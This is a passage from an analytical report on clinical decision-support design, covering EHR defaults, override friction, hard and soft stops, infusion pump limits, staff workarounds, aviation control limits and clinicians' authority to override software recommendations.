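Defaults for prescriptions often have large effects too. When the University of Pennsylvania's health system made generic drugs the default and required doctors to tick a box for the brand name, generic prescribing rose from 75% to 98%, according to Penn Medicine. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, published in 2025, reports that the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7% after 90 days became the default. Before the change, Hispanic patients were 19.9 percentage points less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get the longer supply. Afterwards, the gap was 6.9 points.

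Before-and-after figures like these can exaggerate the effect of a default. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised 36 primary care and emergency sites in New York, with 21,331 patients, to a default of 10 opioid tablets or to their existing settings, which were typically 30 tablets or blank. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by about 16 percentage points at the sites with the new default, but it also rose by nearly 8 points at the sites that kept their existing settings. After adjustment, the default accounted for 7.6 points of the increase.

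Patients at those sites were no more likely overall to need another opioid prescription within 30 days. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the low default led to more repeat prescriptions and emergency visits for the more tightly controlled opioids than for the others. Ten tablets may have been too few for some patients prescribed the more tightly controlled opioids.

Removing a default can also change prescribing. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) report that an emergency department prescribed less after removing the preset quantity for its most common opioid. They compared four months before the change with four months after and had no control group. Bachhuber and colleagues say that two earlier studies of removing opioid defaults had mixed results.

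Raban and colleagues reviewed 18 hospital studies, in which all nine changes to defaults moved care in the intended direction. In one, a hospital removed heart monitoring from its default orders, and the share of patients with a monitoring order fell from 79.1% to 21.3%. Only one of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias, and it did not test a default. After the randomised trials, it is hard to doubt that defaults change what people order. It is less clear that patients do better, since the trials mostly found little or no change in how patients felt or how long they stayed.

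### Prompts that leave the default alone

A hospital can also remind the clinician and leave the default as it is. Neither of the two reminders in Raban and colleagues' review worked, but more recent prompts have been more effective.

*Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults*, a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2026, involved 201 primary care physicians and 1,146 patients aged 65 or over who were taking sedatives or other drugs that are risky at that age. The drugs continued unless the physician acted. One group of physicians got a message at the patient's first visit asking them to start a conversation about stopping, and a reminder at the second visit. Another group got a message at the first visit and a reminder four weeks later. Physicians stopped or tapered at least one drug for 36.8% of patients in the first group, 34.3% in the second and 26.8%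 under usual care.

The two-visit prompt had an effect of about 10 percentage points, which is smaller than that of the palliative care defaults but larger than that of the ticked painkiller box. These comparisons are loose because the tasks are so different. Stopping a sleeping pill that someone has taken for years requires a conversation and often a slow taper, and it would be reckless to let software do it by default. Prompts may be the strongest tool available for decisions like this.

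They don't always work, however. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, published in 2026, examines a trial of six prompts and other screen changes meant to reduce overtreatment of older people with diabetes. A pilot at two clinics had shown an improvement of about 5 percentage points, but the full trial found no effect.

The options in a prompt may matter as much as its timing. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 US physicians two written cases in which they could keep the existing plan or switch to an alternative. Physicians switched in 44% of decisions when the prompt offered one alternative and in 62% when it offered two or more. In the back pain case, the share who replaced an opioid with an NSAID rose from 30.5% to 56.4%. Offering three or four NSAIDs worked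 no better than offering two.

Random clicking can't fully explain the result, although adding options does make a random click more likely to land on an alternative. With one alternative, physicians clicking at random would have switched half the time, but fewer than a third did in the opioid case. The result contradicts a well-known older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which a second alternative made physicians more likely to keep the existing plan. Neither experiment involved real patients, so a hospital should probably test its own prompts before relying on either result.

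### How defaults cause harm

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, analysed 324 reports involving default values in hospital record systems. Of these, 200 involved wrong timing, 71 a wrong dose, and 28 an automatic stop. In most reports that gave the source of the mistake, someone had failed to change a default.

Hospitals reported no harm in 314 of these cases and temporary harm in four. One patient got too much muscle relaxant because a clinician accepted the default dose. Another got an extra dose of morphine because the default time fell too soon after the previous one. A third patient's temperature spiked after a default stop time cancelled an antibiotic. The fourth patient needed a drug to control rising sodium levels, but didn't get it because the order carried the default note "per respiratory therapy" and the nurses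 thought the respiratory team was giving the drug.

These reports can't show how often defaults go wrong, because nobody counted the orders in which the default was right, and staff can report only the errors they notice. They may never notice, for example, that a default dose is slightly too high for a frail patient.

Stopping antibiotic orders by default can help most patients and harm a few. In Raban and colleagues' review, a newborn intensive-care unit that made antibiotic orders stop after 48 hours cut its use of injected and intravenous antibiotics by 25%. Such a stop is dangerous for a patient who still has an infection, unless someone gets a warning before the order ends.

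Defaults can also go out of date. Nine of the Pennsylvania reports described a default that no longer matched current practice. An outdated default dose affects every doctor's patients until somebody edits the form, not only the patients of one doctor who keeps prescribing it.

Some harm is too minor to appear in an error report. A hospital in Rochester, New York, found that a default on its order forms was causing patients to be woken unnecessarily. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, was preset to "every 8 hours", which means at least one dose at night. Staff changed the default to "three times daily", and the share of heparin orders on that schedule rose by 72 percentage points. But the share of doses given at night fell by only about 10 points, probably because the hospital's "three times daily" schedule put the last dose at 11 p.m. At a nearby community hospital, where the last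 dose was at 8 p.m., that share fell by 18 points. Staff had also been sending doctors reminders, so the new default may not explain all of the change.

### When the system should act without review

A hospital must choose what happens to recommendations that nobody reviews. Let *p* be the probability that such a recommendation is right for the patient. (In the earlier formula for appropriate overrides, *p* was the share of alerts that were wrong.) Let *W* be the harm from carrying out a wrong recommendation and *O* the harm from not carrying out a right one.

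If the system acts automatically, it does harm only when the recommendation is wrong, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it waits and nobody comes, the patient suffers only when the recommendation was right, so the expected harm is *pO*. Acting automatically is better only when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pO*.

Suppose the recommendation is right 95% of the time and a wrong action is 30 times as harmful as an omission. If one omission counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 from acting and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from waiting, so the system should wait. It should act only if a wrong action were less than 19 times as harmful as an omission, or if the recommendation were right more than about 96.8% of the time.

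This is why a default that suits palliative care may not suit drugs. In the Tennessee trial, a wrong referral led to an unnecessary phone call. If such a call does half as much harm as missing a patient who needed the referral, the system should act whenever *p* is above one third. Giving a litre of fluid to a patient whose kidneys have failed is much worse than an unnecessary call.

The value of *p* should be estimated from recommendations that go unreviewed, because they may differ from the rest. Clinicians might skip the ones that look obviously right, which would make *p* higher than average. They might also skip the ones that arrive when the ward is overwhelmed and the patients are sickest, which could make *p* lower. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the unreviewed recommendations afterward.

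An average *p* can also hide a group for whom the recommendation is nearly always wrong. An NSAID might be a reasonable default for most patients in San Francisco, but *p* is close to zero for those with a serious contraindication. With its later change, the hospital in effect applied the rule to each group separately.

The formula leaves out time and capacity. An unnecessary consultation may delay one for a patient who needs it, which adds to *W*. *O* usually grows the longer the system waits. Forty-eight hours is a reasonable time for an oncologist to object to a referral, but it is too long for sepsis. A five-minute window would not help much if the nurse is with another patient for ten minutes. For urgent and risky treatments, the system can keep waiting but alert a second person if the first doesn't respond.

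### Whether approval is a real check

If the system waits, someone has to approve its drafts. That protects patients only if the person approving them notices the wrong ones.

Olson and Sarter's experiment gives reason to doubt that requiring consent ensures people catch mistakes, since the pilots often missed the automation's errors even though it needed their consent. Similarly, doctors in Rochester could order checks of vital signs "every shift" with one click. The software scheduled these checks every eight hours on the nurses' worklists but didn't show the doctors the schedule, so many didn't know what they had approved.

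The rule above can be extended to show how good the check needs to be. Suppose reviewers catch a share *h* of the wrong drafts and mistakenly reject a share *f* of the right ones. The expected harm is then

(1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*W* + *pfO*.

With the same numbers as before and no mistaken rejections, the harm is 1.5 × (1 − *h*), where *h* is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch. Ignoring every draft causes a harm of 0.95, so review leaves patients better off only if reviewers catch more than about 37% of the wrong drafts, or 43% if they also reject 10% of the right ones.

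If reviewers caught 65% of the wrong drafts, roughly the rate at which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study resisted wrong answers, the expected harm would fall to about 0.53, well below the harm from acting automatically or from waiting. But those physicians had answered on their own before seeing the AI's answer. A doctor who opens a finished order or a drafted reply to a patient has no answer of their own to compare it with, and would probably catch fewer errors.

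Approving a finished draft takes a click, while rewriting it may take several minutes, so a busy doctor has a reason to accept one that seems good enough. An opt-in design can then have much the same effect as a prefilled order. Penda avoids some of this by having clinicians write their own plan before the software checks it. The drawback is that clinicians often don't use good advice, as happened at Penda.

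A hospital that relies on sign-off could measure *h* directly by asking clinicians to review old drafts with known errors. It could also make approval more meaningful by showing exactly what will happen and when, and by marking the values the software filled in. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority recommended checking whether users can easily tell system-entered data from their own.

### The objection that defaults steer clinicians covertly

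Some people object to defaults even when they work. A doctor is responsible for an order, but the person who designed the form has already influenced it, often without the doctor knowing. Raban and colleagues acknowledge that a default puts the burden of deciding what care is appropriate on the system's designer, who has never met the patient. In *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* (2025), doctors raised a similar worry about steering patients, particularly when the steering isn't transparent. They would presumably worry at least as much about being steered themselves.

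The usual reply is that some default is unavoidable. Before Bachhuber and colleagues changed the opioid setting to 10 tablets, it was often 30, and nobody had asked the doctors about that number either. Even an unticked box steers people, because it favours doing nothing. Doctors' unaided choices can also be unfair, as the gap in statin supplies between Hispanic and white patients suggests.

This reply correctly shows that the hospital must pick something, but it doesn't justify hiding the choice, and an active choice can replace a default when there is time for one. A better reply is that defaults don't seem to need secrecy to work. In the Tennessee trial, clinicians got a message that named the patient, gave the reason for the referral and told them how to stop it. They stopped about one in ten referrals, and completed visits still rose fivefold.

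Openness doesn't make a default safe, however. The painkiller form in San Francisco listed the contraindications in plain view, and clinicians still left the box ticked for patients who had them.

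## How difficult an override should be

Doctors in San Francisco could untick the painkiller with a single click. Other systems take more effort to override, such as a phone call to the pharmacy or a colleague's approval. Designers call this effort friction. It can stop a tired doctor from making a mistake, but it can also stop a doctor who has noticed something the software missed. Almost all the evidence comes from software that follows fixed rules.

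### From a passive notice to a hard stop

| Design | What the user must do to override | Wrong overrides | Right overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | Mostly go ahead, since the user may never see the notice | Go ahead freely |
| One-click dismissal | Close a box | Stop only if the user reads it | Cost a few seconds |
| Stronger soft stop | Retype a value, enter a password or give a reason | Slips often stop; deliberate decisions mostly don't | Cost up to a minute or so |
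| Delay | Wait before continuing | Stop if the user reconsiders | Happen late, which matters if the patient is very ill |
| Second person's approval | Find a colleague and persuade them | Stop if the colleague really checks | Happen late, or not at all if the user gives up |
| Hard stop with no way past | Can't override within the system | Stop, unless staff work outside the system | Stop as well |

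One-click dismissal is the mildest soft stop, while a required approval counts as a hard stop.

Making an alert slightly harder to override may achieve nothing, because clinicians can respond to it without thinking any harder. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared two alerts about prescribing an NSAID with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause bleeding. One was a passive commercial alert, and the other required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the passive alerts and 25% of those that required a response.

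Requiring extra effort works better against slips, such as placing an order for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in which doctors who had to confirm the patient's identity with a click placed 16% fewer wrong-patient orders, and those who had to type the patient's initials, sex and age placed 41% fewer. *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (Green and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar check with a 2.5-second delay in emergency departments. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still about 25% lower two years later.

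Having to type something before overriding an alert makes a doctor look again, which is usually enough to reveal that the wrong chart is open. But it gives no new reason to change course to a doctor who has already decided that a patient on warfarin needs ibuprofen. Password overrides have this weakness, because entering a password takes longer than a click but adds no information about the patient. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines one such design at a hospital in Hokkaido.

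A colleague who is asked about an override can bring new information, and having to ask doesn't always stop staff who are right to override. Hotline workers in Allegheny County had to ask, and they still rejected wrong risk scores.

### The trial of a nearly hard stop

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the most informative experiment on making overrides harder, which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published in 2010. The experiment concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, at two Philadelphia hospitals.

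In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, as was already the practice. In the other group, the ordering software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating on screen that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They used the on-screen option only seven times. Penn Medicine called the design a "nearly hard stop" because getting past it was deliberately inconvenient.

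The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases where the same order would have set off the alert. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the nearly hard stop.

The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. Their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group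 was ethical.

The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 of the patients affected by the block had a delay or a missed treatment. With only four cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. The wording of the message may have caused some of the harm. It told clinicians to phone the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, but it gave no such instruction for warfarin and told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first.

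The main result is also hard to interpret. The researchers counted it as a desired response when a clinician gave up on an antibiotic, even if the patient needed it. A pharmacist in the control group who phoned after 15 minutes might have changed the order too late for the change to count, so the 13.5% may understate how well the phone calls worked. Most importantly, the researchers didn't check how many patients bled after getting both drugs. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that they can't say whether the block prevented more harm than it caused.

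The alert's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians who triggered the alert saw it fewer than four times each on average, so they probably hadn't grown tired of this particular message, but they may have learned how to get past it.

Another alert in the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* may have done more damage. It was meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics around heart surgery, and surgical site infections rose after the hospital introduced it. Otherwise, almost all the studies in the review reported better prescribing.

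### Hard stops compared with soft stops

The Philadelphia trial compared a nearly hard stop with a phone call, so it doesn't show whether a soft stop would have worked as well. Powers and colleagues looked for such comparisons in a 2018 systematic review of 32 studies, which TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises. Eleven of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement with hard stops, as did half of the studies that measured patients' health.

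Only four studies compared hard stops with soft stops directly. Three favoured the hard stop, including one in which it saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, both kinds of alert got doctors to renew orders for physical restraints more reliably, with no difference between the two. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm. Hard stops are clearly good at changing what people order. That may be all a hospital needs to know about duplicate blood tests, because wrongly blocking one usually does little harm.

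### Dose limits in infusion pumps

Smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a rate the nurse sets, often apply both kinds of stop to the same drug. They check the rate against a "library" of soft and hard limits. In an example from AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, a soft limit makes the nurse confirm an insulin rate of 20 units an hour. The worst errors these limits are meant to catch are doses ten or even a hundred times the intended amount.

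*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps issued 33 alerts for every 100 infusions that used the drug library. On average, nurses overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about a large change in rate. Many of the rate changes were probably deliberate, since nurses adjust some drugs repeatedly to suit the patient.

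Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, report that hard limits produced only a small share of the alerts but 68% of what they call "good catches". That share is high partly because they counted every attempt to exceed a hard limit as a catch. It would include cases where a nurse bypassed the drug library by running the same drug in basic mode, which has no drug limits, and cases where the patient needed the higher dose.

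*Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) gives a better idea of what a hard limit adds. It compared data from five hospitals before and after they introduced hard upper limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. The share of alerts that were effective rose from 23.0% to 37.3%, and alerts became slightly rarer. Per 1,000 pump entries, that works out to about 11 effective alerts before the change and 15 after, while ineffective alerts fell from 36 to 25. The average dose increase beyond the soft limit also fell, from 188% to 95%. The study had no control group, and a hard limit forces a change whether or not the dose was wrong.

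*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,589 hard-limit blocks in five intensive-care units in Bogotá in 2023. The limit for the vasopressor noradrenaline was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked doses ranged from 0.9 to 280. An entry of 280 is almost certainly a typing error, but a nurse who enters 0.9 may have a patient in severe shock who needs slightly more than the limit allows.

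A hard limit is easiest to defend at a dose no patient could need. For doses between the usual maximum and the hard limit, a soft limit lets the nurse confirm that the dose is deliberate. Setting the hard limit lower would catch more small errors, but it would also block more treatment for the sickest patients.

Limits also protect only infusions that go through the library. In Bogotá, 34% of infusions ran in basic mode, which bypasses it. It isn't clear how many nurses used basic mode to avoid the limits, since the hospital had only recently introduced the system and staff may still have been learning it.

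### How staff get round an obstacle

The best-known study of workarounds concerns barcode scanning. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software checks both against the order. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five US hospitals from 2003 to 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff and examined override records, and found 15 types of workaround with 31 types of cause.

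Some nurses kept copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, computer carts or their own belt rings. Scanning a copy confirms that the drug is meant for the patient named on the copy, but someone else could be in the bed. Other nurses left the cart in the corridor because it didn't fit in the room, so they couldn't see the cart's warning when they scanned the wrong patient.

Many nurses who bypassed the barcode checks had little choice. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, scanner batteries ran out, and labels tore. Sometimes the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the software would accept only the barcode of one 40 mg tablet. In a month's records from four of the hospitals, nurses had overridden the drug check for 10.3% of doses and the patient check in 4.2% of cases. Those figures would not include nurses who scanned a barcode on a doorjamb instead of the patient's wristband.

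Koppel and colleagues also found that although hospitals often required a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug before a patient received it, that nurse sometimes confirmed without looking at the drug. A check like that takes up two people's time and may make the first nurse less careful.

van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, had observers accompany nurses in four Dutch hospitals. They saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 drug administrations. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high in the evening as in the early morning. The nurse's experience made no clear difference. Busy wards may differ in other ways, but this pattern suggests that more training would do less than more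 staff or quicker scanning. The same team had already found that workarounds were associated with medication errors.

People also get round hard stops, sometimes by entering false information. In one study in Powers and colleagues' review, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. They recorded it no more often than before, and some stopped using the template. Researchers in another study suspected that staff were entering incorrect values to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. When a hospital made a pain assessment compulsory, many clinicians completed it in the fastest way they could, even if the resulting record contradicted itself.

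*A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the US non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops. They are likely to know when staff will be unable to comply with a block. A hospital could also watch staff use the approved route on a busy evening before closing the others.

### When overriding becomes routine

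Friction can also fail when staff use the official override so often that they no longer stop to think. This may have contributed to a death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in December 2017.

The hospital kept drugs on the ward in computer-controlled dispensing cabinets. A cabinet normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has checked it for the patient. An override, meant mainly for emergencies, lets a nurse take a drug without waiting for this check.

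Charlene Murphey, who was 75 and recovering from a brain bleed, was anxious about a scan, so a doctor ordered the sedative midazolam, whose brand name is Versed. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into a medication cabinet, but the cabinet was searching by generic name and the drug didn't come up. Vaught switched to the override function, typed "VE" again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She gave it to Murphey, and nobody monitored Murphey afterwards. Murphey died the next day.

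Vaught had missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. Vecuronium also comes as a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, unlike midazolam. But Vaught later told Tennessee's nursing board that nurses overrode the cabinets every day and couldn't get a bag of fluids without an override. According to Vaught, problems with a new record system had been delaying the cabinets, the hospital had told nurses to use overrides, and Murphey's care had needed at least 20 of them in three days. Vaught was defending a licence at the time, but if this account is right, nurses went through much the same steps for a bag of fluids as for a drug that stops a patient breathing, so the steps could hardly have alerted them to danger.

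In response, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices told hospitals in its 2020–2021 best practices to limit which drugs staff can take by override, require a prescriber's order first, and monitor overrides afterwards. The institute also called for cabinets to require at least five letters of a drug's name in a search. This would probably have prevented the mistake, because typing "Verse" does not bring up vecuronium, and it adds only about a second to each search.

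Hospitals can't simply put paralysing drugs behind a hard stop, because emergency teams need them quickly to insert a breathing tube. The institute recommends storing these drugs apart from others, for example in sealed kits for that procedure. An emergency team can open a kit straight away, and a nurse looking for a sedative is unlikely to open one by accident.

### Testing whether friction pays

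Making overrides more difficult is worthwhile if it prevents more harm by deterring wrong overrides than it causes by deterring right ones and taking up time.

Suppose staff attempt 1,000 overrides, of which 600 are appropriate and 400 are wrong. If requiring a second person's approval deters half of the wrong overrides and a fifth of the appropriate ones, it prevents 200 wrong overrides and 120 appropriate ones. If every mistake does the same harm, the requirement leaves patients with 80 fewer mistakes, not counting the time approval takes.

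The harms are rarely equal. In the terms of the rule for defaults, a wrong override causes harm *O*, because a right recommendation isn't carried out, and giving up on a right override causes harm *W*, because a wrong one is. If *T* is the total cost of the time, approval pays when

200*O* > 120*W* + *T*.

Leaving time aside, approval is worthwhile as long as *W* is less than about 1.67 times *O*. In the Philadelphia trial, *O* was the added risk of bleeding and *W* was the risk from going without a drug the patient needed. Nobody measured either risk, so we can't use this test to decide whether the ethics board was right to stop the trial.

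If each request takes two people five minutes, 1,000 requests take about 167 person-hours, or roughly two person-hours for each mistake avoided on balance. That would be well worth spending to prevent a major bleed, but far too long to spend preventing a duplicate vitamin order.

The example also leaves out the other 480 correct overrides, which go ahead but have to wait for approval. If each wait does a sixth as much harm as a wrong override, the benefit of 80 fewer mistakes disappears. Delay matters most in emergencies, and it's a good reason to let staff act first and have a colleague review the decision afterwards.

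Whether requiring approval does more good than harm also depends on how often staff are right to override. If blocking an appropriate override does as much harm as allowing an inappropriate one, then at these deterrence rates approval helps only when fewer than about 71% of attempted overrides are appropriate. For 1,000 kidney-alert overrides like those in the outpatient review, where 12% were appropriate, approval would deter 440 inappropriate overrides and 24 appropriate ones. For 1,000 of the review's allergy-alert overrides, where 92% were appropriate, it would deter 40 inappropriate overrides and 184 appropriate ones. The deterrence rates would surely differ between the two alert types, but probably not by enough to justify the same rule for both.

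Requiring approval passes the test in the original example because it deters wrong overrides at two and a half times the rate of right ones. A tedious form might deter half of each, preventing 200 wrong overrides and 300 right ones. To find out whether an extra step deters wrong overrides more than right ones, a hospital would need to introduce it for some staff and not others, then review both the overrides that staff abandoned and those they completed.

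### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits that software sets on speed, angle and force to keep the aircraft flying safely. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has mostly used hard limits. While the flight computers are working normally, they prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling hard enough to stall. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches them, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed them.

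Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, roughly twice what an Airbus would normally allow. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. Supporters of hard limits reply that those limits would probably have prevented the dive. With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can also pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling.

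A hard limit depends on correct data. In 2008 a faulty sensor on a Qantas Airbus A330 made the computers act as if the aircraft were close to stalling. They twice pushed the nose down in level flight, injuring dozens of people, and the captain's first attempts to pull it up had no effect. A hospital's hard stop can go wrong in the same way if it relies on last week's kidney test or a mistaken allergy entry, and the doctor at the bedside may be the only person who knows the information is wrong.

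The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an override may exist but still be too difficult to use. Its software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the column had stopped some automatic trim movements on earlier 737s, but it didn't stop MCAS. To stop it permanently, pilots had to recognise the problem, flip two cut-out switches and then turn a wheel by hand to adjust the tail.

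The crew of one Lion Air flight in October 2018 did this and landed safely. The next day, a different crew on the same aircraft countered the software more than 20 times before the plane crashed. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did flip the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel. They switched the electric system back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

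Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A hospital makes the same mistake if it tests an override in a quiet office. It would learn more by timing how long the on-call pharmacist takes to answer at 3 a.m., when the doctor also has another patient. Boeing's redesign compared two sensors, let MCAS act only once for each event, and limited its force so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

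### Reducing alarms before adding friction

People can't give each warning much thought if there are too many of them. The process industries learned this partly from a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms.

EEMUA 191, a guide that a British engineering users' association first published in 1999, sets targets for how many alarms an operator should get. In steady operation, it rates an average of fewer than one every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, sets a similar target of about 150 alarms a day and treats about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes. It also counts something as an alarm only if the operator has to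 respond to it in time, so a message that needs no action shouldn't be an alarm.

These numbers come from industrial experience rather than controlled trials, and they don't transfer directly to hospitals. A safe rate for nurses is probably lower, because watching the plant is most of a control-room operator's job, whereas a nurse has patients to wash, treat and talk to.

Suppose a doctor gets 60 alerts in a ten-hour shift and dismisses each in three seconds, which takes three minutes in all. If the hospital worries that the doctor is missing important alerts and requires a two-minute call to a pharmacist for every override, the calls could take two hours. The doctor will look for ways to avoid the calls, and the pharmacist will probably start approving requests without much thought. If the hospital first removes the 54 alerts that hardly ever matter, calls about the other six will take at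 most 12 minutes.

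## Who may override, and what protects them

Cutting useless alerts gives staff more time to think about the rest. That won't help the patient if a nurse who spots a wrong recommendation has no permission to reject it, or expects trouble for doing so.

To override software safely, a person needs technical ability, formal authority and protection. Technical ability means the screen, pump or cabinet lets them do something else. Formal authority means the hospital's rules and their professional licence permit it. Protection means they won't lose shifts, a promotion or their job over a reasonable override, though it may or may not cover lawsuits.

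Hospitals often provide one of these without the others. Doctors in the Philadelphia trial had the authority to prescribe an antibiotic alongside warfarin, but the software blocked the order. In Nashville, RaDonda Vaught could open the drug cabinet with an override, and by her account the hospital had told nurses to do so. Neither the access nor the instruction protected her after her patient died. Tennessee's nursing board revoked her licence in 2021, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. The jury was judging a fatal drug mix-up as well as an override, and permission to open a cabinet shouldn't excuse giving the wrong drug. Any rule that protects people who override the software also has to address careless overrides.

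### How authority differs by role

A 26-bed ward for soft tissue injuries in Shenzhen, China, has unusually explicit rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ward combines sensors with DeepSeek, a large language model. The system suggests diagnoses, herbal formulas and acupuncture points, and reminds nurses of tasks.

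Physicians on the ward may override anything the system recommends. Nurses may reject a reminder to measure vital signs or turn a patient, but they must consult a physician before overriding a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment. When the model proposes a traditional Chinese medicine diagnosis, the software first compares it with the patient's symptoms and test results. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then accepts, modifies or rejects it.

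These rules roughly follow the usual division of work between nurses and physicians, but some tasks could belong to either. For example, turning a patient is a nursing task, but it is also part of the treatment for a pressure sore. The word "consult" leaves open whether the physician has to agree, and what happens to the patient in the meantime. Peng and colleagues report that nurses walked less and answered alerts faster after the system arrived. They don't report how often nurses overrode it or how long a consultation took, so it is hard to judge whether the rule is safe.

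In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and hospital rules called for a blood test. Beebe was confident the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce some of the same signs. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she turned out to be wrong, so she drew the blood.

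Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, and a physician who overheard the argument chose a different treatment. A hospital can separate these two powers. Any nurse could pause a treatment that looks dangerous, but only a physician could substitute another. Nurses are already expected to question orders they think unsafe, so this would extend that duty to treatments that software recommends.

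Pausing can also be risky. When a physician is nearby, holding back a litre of fluid delays treatment by a minute or two. If the only physician is in surgery, a patient who does have sepsis could wait an hour. A workable rule would therefore name the person to call, set a time limit and name a second person in case the first doesn't answer. Otherwise the approval requirement stops right overrides as well as wrong ones.

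### California: one bill signed, one vetoed

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, a bill about clinicians' authority, and vetoed AB 2575, a bill about their protection. The California Nurses Association had sponsored both.

California's AB 1979 requires health care providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement, within the scope of practice their licence allows, when decision support informs a patient's care. The bill is now Chapter 854 of the state's 2026 statutes, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

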